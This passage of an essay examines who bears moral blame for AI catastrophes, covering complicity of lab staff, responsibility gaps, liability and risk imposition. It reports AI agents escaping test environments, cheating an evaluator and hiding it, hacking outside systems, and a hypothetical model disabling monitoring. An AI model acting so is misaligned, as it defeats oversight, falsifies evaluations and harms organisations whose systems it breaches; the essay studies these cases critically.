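Bhargava and Velasquez were right that blame doesn't come in a fixed amount, and Jiang and Naumov discuss an example from Joseph Halpern that shows why. Two factories pollute a river and the fish die, which would not have happened if only one had polluted. Each factory could have saved all the fish by stopping, so each is responsible for all the deaths. If we split the blame, each factory would be less guilty because the other also polluted. If it had taken a hundred factories to kill any fish, each would bear almost no blame for killing them all.

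Victims should receive compensation only once, so the more the lab pays, the less its directors owe. But a fine on the lab doesn't change what the chief executive knew when he proposed the release. If the lab had a habit of dropping tests before deadlines, the lab is to blame for that habit and he is to blame for going along with it. He may be more to blame if he created it.

Several people can each be fully to blame for the same catastrophe, in the sense that the involvement of others doesn't reduce anyone's blame. They need not be equally to blame, since an engineer may have known much less than the chief executive. Even if the harm were divided among them, each person's share could be large. A 1 per cent chance of two million deaths, divided equally among 1,000 staff, is 20 expected deaths each.

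In practice, though, having many culprits can make it harder to hold any of them to account. Jiang and Naumov mention the "circle of blame", in which everyone points at someone else, and the bystander effect, in which people fail to act because they expect others to. A safety lead may do nothing about a bad release because he assumes the board will stop it, while the board does nothing because it assumes he would have resigned if the release were really dangerous.

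### What makes someone complicit?

Most of a lab's employees never decide whether to release a model, but they help the people who do. Philosophers discuss this kind of involvement as complicity. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz considers the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no one airman made a noticeable difference to the destruction. Kutz holds that each airman was still accountable for it, because each intentionally did his part in what they were doing together. On this view, an engineer can't excuse herself by saying her code was one file among thousands.

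The lab's staff together intentionally build and release a system that they may know to be dangerous. Unlike the airmen, who meant to bomb the city, they don't mean to kill anybody. The wrong they share in is therefore taking the risk, and the deaths count against them as a result of that risk.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) is more helpful for distinguishing degrees of complicity. They consider how bad the main wrong is, how central a person's contribution is to it, how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose, and whether she acted voluntarily and knew what she was contributing to. The table applies these factors to the release, leaving out those that are the same for everyone.

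| | Centrality | Knowledge | Shared purpose | Ease of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The release needs his proposal | He has read both reports | He wants this launch | He can wait, but may lose money or his post |
| Director | She casts one of four yes votes | She has the safety lead's letter | She wants the lab to succeed | She can vote no at little cost |
| Safety lead | High if the lab needs his signature | He understands the danger best | He opposes this launch | He can refuse to sign, but may lose his job |
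| Engineer | Low, since colleagues could do her task | She may have heard rumours | She shares the lab's general aims | It depends on her savings and other offers |
| Investor | High for early money, lower later | He knows the general danger | He wants a return | He can easily drop his demand about the launch date |

The director is more to blame than one might think from her single vote, because she would have lost so little by refusing. The safety lead's purpose is the strongest point in his defense, but if he signed, it may not be enough to clear him.

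Lepora and Goodin also hold that it can be right, all things considered, to be complicit in a wrong. They discuss the refugee camps that formed after the 1994 Rwandan genocide. Many of the killers had fled to the camps, controlled them, and lived partly on the aid. Relief workers who stayed helped murderers recover, but those who left abandoned sick people who had done nothing wrong. Even if staying was justified, those who stayed contributed to something terrible and had to be able to say what good outweighed it.

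### The excuses developers give

Researchers have asked AI developers how they see their own part. For *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers*, they held semi-structured interviews with 40 developers and found more than 20 themes, including what developers thought an ethical developer was like. A later article, Griffin, Green and Welie's *Excuses, excuses* (2025), draws on existing studies of this kind and compares what developers said with Thompson's work on many hands. According to Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* (2025), a news summary of the article, it uses 12 empirical studies and identifies four excuses:

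- Intention: developers say they are responsible only for the uses they intended. Griffin and her colleagues reply that someone who can foresee misuse must at least design against it.
- Ignorance: developers say they can't predict how others will use a system. The reply is that the people who choose and refine its data are among the best placed to do so.
- Compulsion: developers say their employer made them do it. The authors accept that the pressure is real, but point out that developers often have discretion over parameters and thresholds.
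- Inevitability: developers say that some harm is the unavoidable price of progress. The reply is that a harm we can see coming is one we should prepare for.

Some developers in these studies had strong moral convictions, while others admitted they had never seriously considered how their code affected society. Many wanted to discuss ethical worries but had few trusted colleagues to talk to. Some had deliberately written poor code when their employers asked for something unethical, and others had stopped raising concerns because they expected managers to ignore them. Other studies suggest that these attitudes are common and fairly old. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers mostly assigned the main responsibility to users. Many participants in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) regarded moral questions as settled or outside technical work.

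These findings concern AI developers in general, so they may not describe the small group who train frontier systems. Ignorance is a much weaker excuse at a lab whose senior researchers openly discuss human extinction. The lack of trusted colleagues is partly the employer's fault. A lab that punishes objections makes its engineers less free to refuse, which may reduce their blame and increase the lab's.

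### Leaving and staying

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large stage of training, where a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. In a series of posts, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

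Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared what the pressure to win would do, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. His main objection was to the race itself. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him calling it a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* printed a Croatian version of his posts, in which he added that anyone who rushes the problem of aligning AI with human values should first be extraordinarily certain that there is no better way forward.

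By Lepora and Goodin's factors, Coxon had good reason to worry about his own part. Pretraining is central to making systems more capable, and he understood the danger. He could also refuse, though at a price. Mint reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff received their first shares after six.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* infers that he considers fear of less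 careful rivals a good enough reason to carry on, but his post describes the risk without giving his reasons for staying.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport was furious with Hubinger and a colleague who had written something similar. He said they had declared no interest in stopping. Neither of the posts he quotes contains such a declaration, but his complaint still has some merit. Newport doubts that agents built on today's language models can become superintelligent on their own. He blames the staff largely for continuing with work that they themselves believe could kill everyone.

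Coxon and Hubinger may both have chosen rightly, though their answers seem opposed, because Coxon's work made systems more capable and Hubinger's is supposed to make them safer. Other researchers were also leaving labs or joining them. Joe Benton left Anthropic and told a reporter that nobody could oversee AI systems at the scale at which the labs were training them, according to an account in the Cyprus Mail. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, warned that most people could die and announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

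### Carlsmith's defence and his critics

The most detailed defence of joining a lab comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) contains admissions that a critic might have written. He gives the technology that companies like Anthropic are building a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He also thinks that its medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the danger, so that the only viable justification for building it is that somebody else might do so anyway. (Whether that is a good justification is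 a separate question.)

He still joined, for two main reasons. First, he tentatively believes that Anthropic does more good than harm. A leading lab can study frightening behaviour in the newest models, share what it learns, set good standards for the industry and support regulation. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he admits that the comparison should also account for what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

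Second, he doesn't think his decision depends on whether he is right about the company. He accepts that a new employee should expect, by default, to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. But an individual's work can have the opposite effect, and he believes this is true of some safety researchers, including Hubinger. He recognises that joining might be impermissible even if it does more good than harm, but he has a fairly strong intuition that it is permissible for at least some people.

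One reader of Carlsmith's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that it "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". The reader thought that Carlsmith was straining to defend a job he already knew to be unconscionable, and that he had ignored ways of opposing the labs from outside, such as working for an international treaty. Another reader answered that Carlsmith simply disagreed about how strong the objections and replies were. The charge that he ignored outside opposition isn't quite fair, because he discusses the view that safety advocates should concentrate on restraining the labs from outside. He replies that the world also needs technical safety research and that insiders can help bring about restraint.

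A better argument against him uses only his own premises. He thinks the benefits don't justify the risk and that no company should be allowed to impose it, so he is joining a project he believes a wiser world would forbid. He understands the danger as well as anyone, and he could easily have refused. His work may make Claude safer, but it may also make Claude a better product, and his reputation as a careful critic may lead people to trust the company more than they should. Safety researchers at every lab can tell themselves that their own work is an exception. If they all stay for that reason, each lab gets the talent and credibility it needs to keep going.

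The case for Carlsmith is also strong. Anthropic would have given Claude some character whether or not he joined, and if models like it become very powerful, that character could matter to everyone. Refusing would have kept him out of the project, but the people exposed to the risk care how large it is, not whether he took part. If all conscientious people refuse such jobs, the labs will fill them with people who worry less. He also tried to limit the false reassurance by saying publicly, before he started, how dangerous he thought the company was.

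Lepora and Goodin's account lets us accept much of both cases. Carlsmith is a participant despite his good intentions, but his participation may be justified if it reduces the risk by enough. He has to judge this from inside the company, though, where he has reasons to reach a convenient answer. He also published the essay on the forum LessWrong, where one reader argued that someone evaluating Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose huge sums if the evaluation suggests that training should stop. An Anthropic employee replied that the value of his shares hardly affected his decisions, and that his social surroundings and secure, high-status job biased him more. Another reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly to donate and partly for his own security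 and family, and to keep thinking about it.

It seems a safety researcher can be justified in working at such a lab, but she needs more than a general hope of doing good. She should be able to say how her work lowers the risk, be free to contradict the company in public, and decide in advance what would make her leave. Carlsmith does well on the freedom to speak. He needs Anthropic's approval only for public writing about his work there, and he says he would have a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing what he wanted. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and hopes he would admit it if joining had been a mistake, but he doesn't say what level of danger would make him leave. Someone whose work mainly makes systems more capable will find it much harder to say how that work lowers the risk.

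Leaving can also influence others, besides ending a person's own complicity. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that Coxon's posts drew many responses from other researchers and from lawmakers of both parties. Four days after he resigned, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace. His resignation can't fully explain their call, because the public had also just learned how OpenAI's agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, had also confirmed what Coxon said, which probably helped.

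Investors have an easier choice than either man. The same month, the Cyprus Mail reported that OpenAI was considering a funding round that would double its valuation to $1.5 trillion. Anyone who joins such a round has heard the warnings from the labs' own researchers and can refuse without losing a job. Investors also cannot usually say, as Hubinger might, that their daily work makes the systems safer. They could defend their involvement if they made their money conditional on better testing, but not if they asked only for an earlier launch.

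## Does the lab answer for what its AI, or a stranger using it, does?

The people who ran the lab with the four bad test runs can also say in their defence that none of them switched off a power station. In one version of the catastrophe, the AI system did it while pursuing a goal its makers never wanted. In another, a hostile group did it with the system's help. In both versions, another agent acted between the release and the deaths, so the lab may say that it is responsible only for the release.

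### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias stated the first version of this defence in general terms in 2004. He argued that the makers of a learning machine cannot in principle predict what it will do, and so cannot be responsible for it. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* retells one of his examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer. Its programmers did everything they could to stop it from missing a cancer but took much less care over false alarms, and it gives many healthy people a frightening diagnosis. Matthias thought society had to either give up learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap", where a harm seems to call for blame but nobody deserves enough of it.

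Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued, in a passage List quotes, that we can blame the officer who orders their use only by sometimes blaming him for things he couldn't control. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) imagines armed drones that mistake a mountain village for an insurgent base and fire on a girl talking to a friend on a walkie-talkie. The developers can say they never intended this and point to the politicians who bought the drones. The politicians can point to the officers, and the officers to the soldiers who switched the drones on.

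The argument behind these cases has two premises about people and one about machines:

1. The people who make and use a learning system cannot predict what it will do, or control it while it acts.
2. People deserve blame for a harm only if they could have predicted it and had control over whether it happened.
3. So when such a system does harm on its own, no human being deserves blame for it.
4. The system doesn't deserve blame either, because it isn't the kind of thing that can.
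5. So nobody deserves blame.

We readily accept that no one is responsible for the harm a hurricane does. Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap, which List adopts, explains why the same conclusion bothers us more when an AI does the harm. A gap arises only when something that can act in at least a minimal way does the harm, and when a normal person who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it.

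### What the makers can predict

Premise 1 is true of particular acts but much less true of kinds of act. A fire insurer can't say which houses will burn down next year, but it has a good idea of how many will. Similarly, the lab couldn't have predicted which safeguards its system would disable, or in which country. But the system had switched off a monitoring program in 4 test runs out of 50. At that rate, the chance of 100 independent runs without another such act would be 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000.

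Premise 2 is plausible only if being able to predict the kind of harm is enough for responsibility. Someone who drives past a school at twice the speed limit can't know which child he might hit, and nobody thinks this excuses him. So the two premises are both plausible only if "predict" means something different in each. Matthias's example has the same problem. His programmers couldn't tell which healthy patients would get a false diagnosis, but they had decided to take less care over false alarms than over missed cancers, and they can be asked to defend that decision.

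The point about control fails too, because a lab that can no longer control its system still chose to build something unpredictable and controlled its release. List would argue that unpredictability alone doesn't absolve manufacturers, and Wood (2024) similarly argues that behind almost every "autonomous" weapon an army uses, there is a person who decided to deploy it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also concludes that autonomous AI does not create a responsibility gap.

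Peter Königs calls the responsibility gap a "philosophical mirage". As *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* reports, he counts something as a gap only if nobody was careless or malicious and the machine's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible. He thinks few real cases pass this test. The article replies with the example of a system that a loose collection of people build in a garage, each working on one part. None of them may have done enough wrong to account for the harm, and together they may be too disorganised to count as a group agent. That seems possible, but a frontier lab is far more organised, with test teams, release committees and people whose job is to imagine what could go wrong.

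A small responsibility gap remains. List describes a case in which a system did harm even though its developers, owners, operators and regulators were all conscientious. If the harm was also of a kind that no reasonable inquiry would have revealed, premises 1 and 2 are both true in the sense that matters, and no human being is to blame. A lab that relies on this argument has to show that it did inquire.

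### Does AI add anything new?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that pessimists, who want to halt AI because of the responsibility gap, and optimists, who hope to bridge it, both wrongly assume that technology has opened one. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that AI raises no new problem here because every supposed AI gap is either the problem of many hands or a question about whether groups can be responsible. On this view, the passing of blame after the drone attack would be no different if the weapon had been an ordinary missile that the same people had bought, ordered and fired.

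If so, blaming the group might close the gap. Taylor found several philosophical models of collective responsibility to be of limited use here. Some don't apply to the deployment of AI, and others apply but don't yield enough responsibility to remove the problems people associate with having nobody to hold responsible. The first objection is stronger against a group made up of an army, its suppliers and a parliament than against one company with its own decision procedures. The second is harder to dismiss, because victims may want someone who can feel guilt, and a company can't. Blaming the company also doesn't close the gap in List's case where everyone took care, since the company had been careful too.

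### Answering for harm without being to blame

Goetze accepts that no human being is blameworthy for what an autonomous system does, but argues that computing professionals must still take responsibility for it. His model is vicarious responsibility, in which one agent is responsible for the behaviour of another. He calls the bond between them moral entanglement. *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024) explains that this bond varies in strength, so that a parent is more entangled with a misbehaving toddler than a citizen is with a state that commits wrongs. By this measure, a lab's entanglement with its AI is close to the parent's, because the lab chose what to train the system on, decided when to release it and takes the profits.

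List uses the same comparison with parents to argue the opposite, since parents don't normally answer for their adult children. But that is because adults can answer for themselves. Until an AI system can do so too, the comparison supports Goetze's view.

But Goetze concedes too much. A lab that had ignored the four bad runs could excuse itself by citing his claim that makers are not to blame and need only take responsibility. His account works best for the small gap that remains when the lab has been careful.

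In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener explains why even a careful lab would be answerable, like Duff's driver who hit the parked car. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener says this driver is "strictly" answerable to the parents, because he caused the harm and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if he did everything the duty required.

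The argument rests on John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to act on doesn't disappear. If I had a reason to take my children to the beach today and didn't, I now have a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. On Kiener's view, a driver who tried to keep pedestrians safe and failed likewise has to do the next best thing. David Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident doesn't reflect the driver's.

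Kiener's view seems right for labs, whether or not it is right for drivers. Someone who starts a dangerous activity that affects the public can't reasonably expect to avoid answering for it when it goes wrong. But the same reasoning covers software engineers, testers, compliance officers and users, so Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap. Answering is easy enough that all of these people can do it, but compensation is expensive, and someone has to decide who pays.

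### Moral machines or a transfer of liability

List proposes settling who is responsible before any harm occurs, so that nobody can escape responsibility by saying that "the algorithm did it". Regulators would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself were fit to bear responsibility, or if its legal representatives had accepted responsibility for what it did. The first option means rejecting premise 4 for systems that can judge right and wrong and act on that judgement. List thinks developers might build such systems by programming moral rules into them or by training them on examples of good decisions. The second option could be strict liability, under which an owner or operator pays for the harm whether or not anyone was at fault.

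*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List, argues against both options. It says that requiring machines to be moral agents is too demanding. A diagnostic system might soon make fewer mistakes than doctors without being a moral agent, and banning it would lead to avoidable deaths. The comment also called AI that can reason "largely conceptual", a description that is now outdated. But a system that can discuss ethics fluently may still break the rules it recites, so a regulator would find it hard to tell whether a system met List's standard.

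The comment objects mainly that the transfer is unfair. We need it only where nobody is fully responsible, yet it makes somebody fully liable. Strict liability for bad food does the same, but the harms there are far smaller than those of a mistaken military strike. If the transfer is fair because the company has agreed to pay, the comment argues, then this is just ordinary corporate responsibility and AI has added nothing. For medical AI, it suggests no-fault insurance, which would compensate patients without declaring anyone liable.

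The charge of unfairness is much weaker for a frontier lab than for a hospital that bought a system it couldn't inspect, where it may be sound. The lab chose the activity, profits from it and knows more than anyone about how to make it safer, and it can owe payment for damage without being guilty of it. List can accept the second point. If every workable transfer ends with the company paying, the company should pay. Insurance would help victims, but it would do little for safety unless careless labs paid much higher premiums than careful ones.

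The danger in List's first option is that a lab could declare its system a responsible agent, give it a small bank account and disclaim responsibility for the harm it causes. List tries to prevent this by requiring assets, guarantees or insurance that would cover the harm. Even then, responsibility should not pass from the lab to the system while the lab still trains it, sells it and can change its values.

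### Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the environments where the company was training and testing them. (An agent here is a system that uses software tools to carry out long tasks on its own.) *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) summarises a brief on the incident by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. The agents communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. After OpenAI wiped the message board they had been using, the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting.

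No human directed the individual steps, as a responsibility gap requires. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The company could therefore say that it neither controlled nor foresaw the attack.

The first half of that defence is weak because, as already noted, OpenAI chose to run the agents. The second half is also weak, at least for the kind of event involved. Some of the agents were in cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a system can break into things. A lab that runs such a test has reason to expect attempted break-ins, and should ask what will happen if the system uses its skills to break out of the test environment. OpenAI didn't need to predict that the target would be Hugging Face.

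It is harder to judge what OpenAI should have made of the traffic in May. Goetze describes two philosophical accounts of when ignorance is itself blameworthy. On Michael Zimmerman's account, the ignorance must result from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong. OpenAI would then be to blame for missing the warning only if, say, someone had knowingly skipped an investigation that the company owed to others. For George Sher, it can be enough that the ignorance came from the traits that make the person who he is. A company's closest equivalent to such traits is its procedures and habits. If OpenAI missed the warning because nobody had the job of asking what odd traffic meant, that would count against the company on Sher's account, even if no engineer did anything she knew was wrong.

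Sher's view fits organisations better, because a company can decide in advance how much attention it will pay. But it doesn't show that OpenAI was to blame. Large computing systems produce strange traffic all the time, and a warning looks much clearer in hindsight. A fair judgement would depend on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, who received this one, and whether any rule required them to stop the tests until someone could explain it. On the panel's account, it is reasonable to suspect negligence. The charge would be much more serious if the company had restarted its evaluations knowing what the agents had done, without good reason to think it could contain them.

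Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. That is about one incident for every 35,000 transcripts. Nobody could have predicted which tests would produce these incidents, but a lab that runs tests on that scale should expect some rare behaviour. Anthropic could apparently have run the same search before OpenAI's disclosure. Any lab that now loses control of an agent in this way will find it very hard to call the event unforeseeable.

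### When a stranger does the harm

Suppose instead that the system worked as its makers intended and a hostile group used it to bring down the networks. Nobody would call this a responsibility gap, because the attackers are plainly to blame. The lab may argue that the attackers' free choice, rather than its own conduct, caused the harm. Common sense gives this argument some support. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites an observation by the legal theorists Hart and Honoré that people tend to treat free and deliberate human acts as the real causes of what follows.

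There is also a good moral reason to limit our responsibility for what other people do with the things we give them. If we had to answer for all of it, nobody could sell a kitchen knife or teach chemistry. We are generally entitled to assume that adults will behave decently.

But this entitlement doesn't apply to someone whose duty is to guard against criminals. A security guard who leaves the vault open can't plead that the robber chose freely, because the bank hired him to stop robbers. Labs accept the same kind of duty when they test whether their systems would help with weapons and cyberattacks. The developers who told Griffin and her colleagues that they were responsible only for intended uses were in effect denying this duty.

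Foreseeability matters here as before. A lab can't know which of its customers is planning an attack. But if it has 50 million users and one in a million wants to kill on a large scale, it has 50 such users and should design the system with them in mind. A knife maker also has customers who want to kill many people, but a knife doesn't enable them to kill two million.

The attackers' choice reduces the lab's blame if the attack was of a kind that nobody could reasonably have expected, if the lab had taken strong precautions and the attackers went to great lengths to defeat them, or if the system gave them only information they could have found in any library. Otherwise, it mostly changes what the lab is to blame for. The attackers are guilty of murder, while the lab is guilty of carelessly or recklessly giving them the means, and the attackers' greater guilt does not reduce the lab's.

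A lab has much less control over how a model is used once it publishes the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines. While the lab keeps them private, customers have to use its servers, where it can look for signs of an attack, block accounts and withdraw the model. It can't do any of this with copies that other people hold, and some of those people will train the safeguards away.

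Publishing a model does not make a lab less responsible for an attack carried out with it, because the lab gave up control on purpose. Its one chance to prevent misuse is before release, so it should judge the release by what the worst likely user could do with the model. Many models would not help that user much, and there are good reasons to publish them. Outside researchers can study them, and smaller firms don't have to depend on a few large ones. If a model would seriously help someone planning a mass killing, those benefits would have to be enormous to justify publishing it. Theft is an intermediate case, in which the lab's blame depends on how well it protected the weights and how valuable it knew they were.

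### Whom people blame

Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments in which British and American participants read a story about a user, an AI system and hacked bank accounts, then rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, with about 160 people, the researchers varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| What happened in the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
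| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

People were willing to blame an AI, but they blamed a human in the same role more. When the researchers reversed the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human decided to hack, people gave the human a blame score of 94 and the AI about 25.

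The fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In one version, a criminal told the system to hack. The developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants blamed the criminal significantly more than the developer. But they thought the developer was better placed to foresee the harm, and their ratings of how much each had caused it did not differ significantly. In the other version, the user asked only for money, and the developer had never run the tests. Participants rated the developer's blame and causal role almost the same as in the first version.

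This seems to conflict with the ladder of fault, which ranks knowingly ignoring a danger as worse than failing to look for it. Perhaps participants saw skipping the tests as a deliberate choice, and so no better than ignoring a known danger. The experiment can't settle this, because the two versions also differed in what the user had done, and finding no significant difference doesn't show that people judged the two developers alike.

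*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people tend to hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the teammate is an AI than when it is another human. In four studies, about 1,800 participants in all read about a two-member team at a bank that made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting loan applicants in a discriminatory way. The story left unclear which member had caused it. The difference in responsibility assigned to the human was 7 to 14 points out of 100, and it appeared even when participants had to imagine being the human themselves. The researchers think this happens because people see an AI as having less autonomy. They did not register their plans in advance, so a replication would be welcome.

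The two sets of results come from different situations, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that the AI had chosen the crime, while Nyilasy and colleagues' participants had to guess who had gone wrong. When people don't know what happened inside a team, they seem to assume the human was in charge. A bank employee whose employer gave her a faulty system could therefore get more of the blame, and the lab that made the system could get less.

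Experts more firmly hold the labs responsible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which the specialists gave anonymous ratings over three rounds and could revise them after seeing one another's reasons. On a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible), the median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. Members of the public affected by AI scored 2 or 3 for most risks, though the specialists thought that these people and AI users were the most vulnerable.

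The same experts estimated that, without further precautions, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. "Catastrophic" could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so these are not all forecasts of mass death. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5 per cent, which fell to 12 per cent if governments and companies took practical, affordable measures.

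These findings don't establish who deserves blame. The Delphi experts judged who should deal with the risks, based on obligation, ability and causal influence, but having such a duty doesn't make a lab blameworthy, since the lab could fulfil it. Participants in the experiments did rate blame, but their answers changed with details that shouldn't matter. In their fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its instructions. When the AI had chosen to hack, the user's average blame was 28, compared with 50 when the AI had been described as a single system. The user had done exactly the same thing in both stories, and describing the AI in more detail can't make the user less guilty.

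People's expectations of a lab can still affect what it owes. A hospital or water company that expects the lab to have tested for a danger may not test for it themselves. A lab that knows others rely on it this way has to do the testing or tell them plainly that it hasn't.

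## When is it wrong to expose everyone to a small chance of catastrophe?

Anyone who drives a car, heats a flat with gas or flies a plane over a town exposes other people to a small chance of death. Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A rule against all risk imposition would forbid nearly everything people do. But suppose a man spins the cylinder of a gun with a hundred chambers and one bullet, then fires at a sleeping stranger for fun. The chamber is empty, and she never finds out. He has still wronged her badly, although her chance of dying was only 1 per cent. Before we can judge a lab that releases a dangerous system, we need to know what separates the driver from the man with the gun.

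The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* by asking you to imagine riding in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills all four of you. You say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He thinks three differences give Altman even more reason to hold back. Nobody has reliable odds for a new AI system. The system could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it puts eight billion lives at stake. And Altman, unlike the driver, does not ask the people he would put at risk.

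His argument about the stakes is weaker than his other two. If each person in the taxi has 40 years left, a 1 per cent chance of death shortens each of their lives by about five months on average, in exchange for five minutes. An AI system that helped to cure most diseases could offer people a much better trade. To find out whether it does, we have to compare the benefits with the risk, and the most direct way to do that is to multiply the size of each possible gain or loss by its probability.

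### Eight thousand expected deaths

To calculate an act's expected value, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If we judge acts by their expected value, a lab may release a system only if no alternative has a higher one. Häggström calculates that a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average (8,000,000,000 × 0.000001), which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". A 2 per cent chance would amount to 160 million.

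He doesn't treat the 8,000 deaths as decisive, because calculations of this kind give strange results when the probabilities are tiny. Every time you cross a street, you might start a chain of events that ends in a global disaster, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war, but that isn't a reason to stay at home. The results are even stranger if we count people who haven't been born. On a conservative estimate, the planet could have 10^16 future inhabitants, so a one in a million chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 10 billion lives. If we also count people who might live in other galaxies, even a 10^-30 chance could mean an expected loss of trillions. Decision theorists have argued for years about whether to trust such results, which resemble Pascal's wager that even a slim chance of heaven outweighs everything else.

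People who think the labs should go faster often raise this doubt, and it is reasonable when an argument rests on a one in a billion chance. It also counts against a lab that justifies its gambles by a remote chance of saving trillions of future people. But it doesn't apply to a risk of 2 per cent, let alone the higher figures some lab leaders have given. A patient who worries about a one in fifty chance of dying in an operation isn't making a mistake about tiny probabilities. A threat also isn't improbable just because it sounds strange. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

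If some risks of extinction are small enough to accept and others aren't, there must be a limit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from AI, and according to Häggström, Aaronson puts his own at 2 per cent. Aaronson's reason is that many other things could wipe us out, and AI might save us from them. Häggström doesn't endorse the figure, and says only that his own limit is far above 10^-30 and far below the current risk, which he puts at well over 10 per cent. He accepts that people can dispute this estimate, but thinks developers have to show that the risk is small before they release anything.

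He also warns against applying such a limit to one release at a time. If Altman may take a 2 per cent risk with GPT-5, he may presumably take another with GPT-6, and other companies may do the same with their own models. The danger then builds up, as it did for the lab that made ten releases at 1 per cent each. If the risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe after n such releases is 1 − 0.98^n, which passes 50 per cent at the 35th release.

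The risks may not be independent. If 34 systems have done no harm, we have some reason to expect the same of the next one, though not much if it is far more capable. The warning still holds even if the exact sum is wrong. Aaronson's 2 per cent covers AI development as a whole. To keep the total risk within 2 per cent over 35 equally risky releases, counting every company's, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06 per cent. A lab that considers 2 per cent acceptable therefore can't take that much risk on its next product alone.

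### The case for speed

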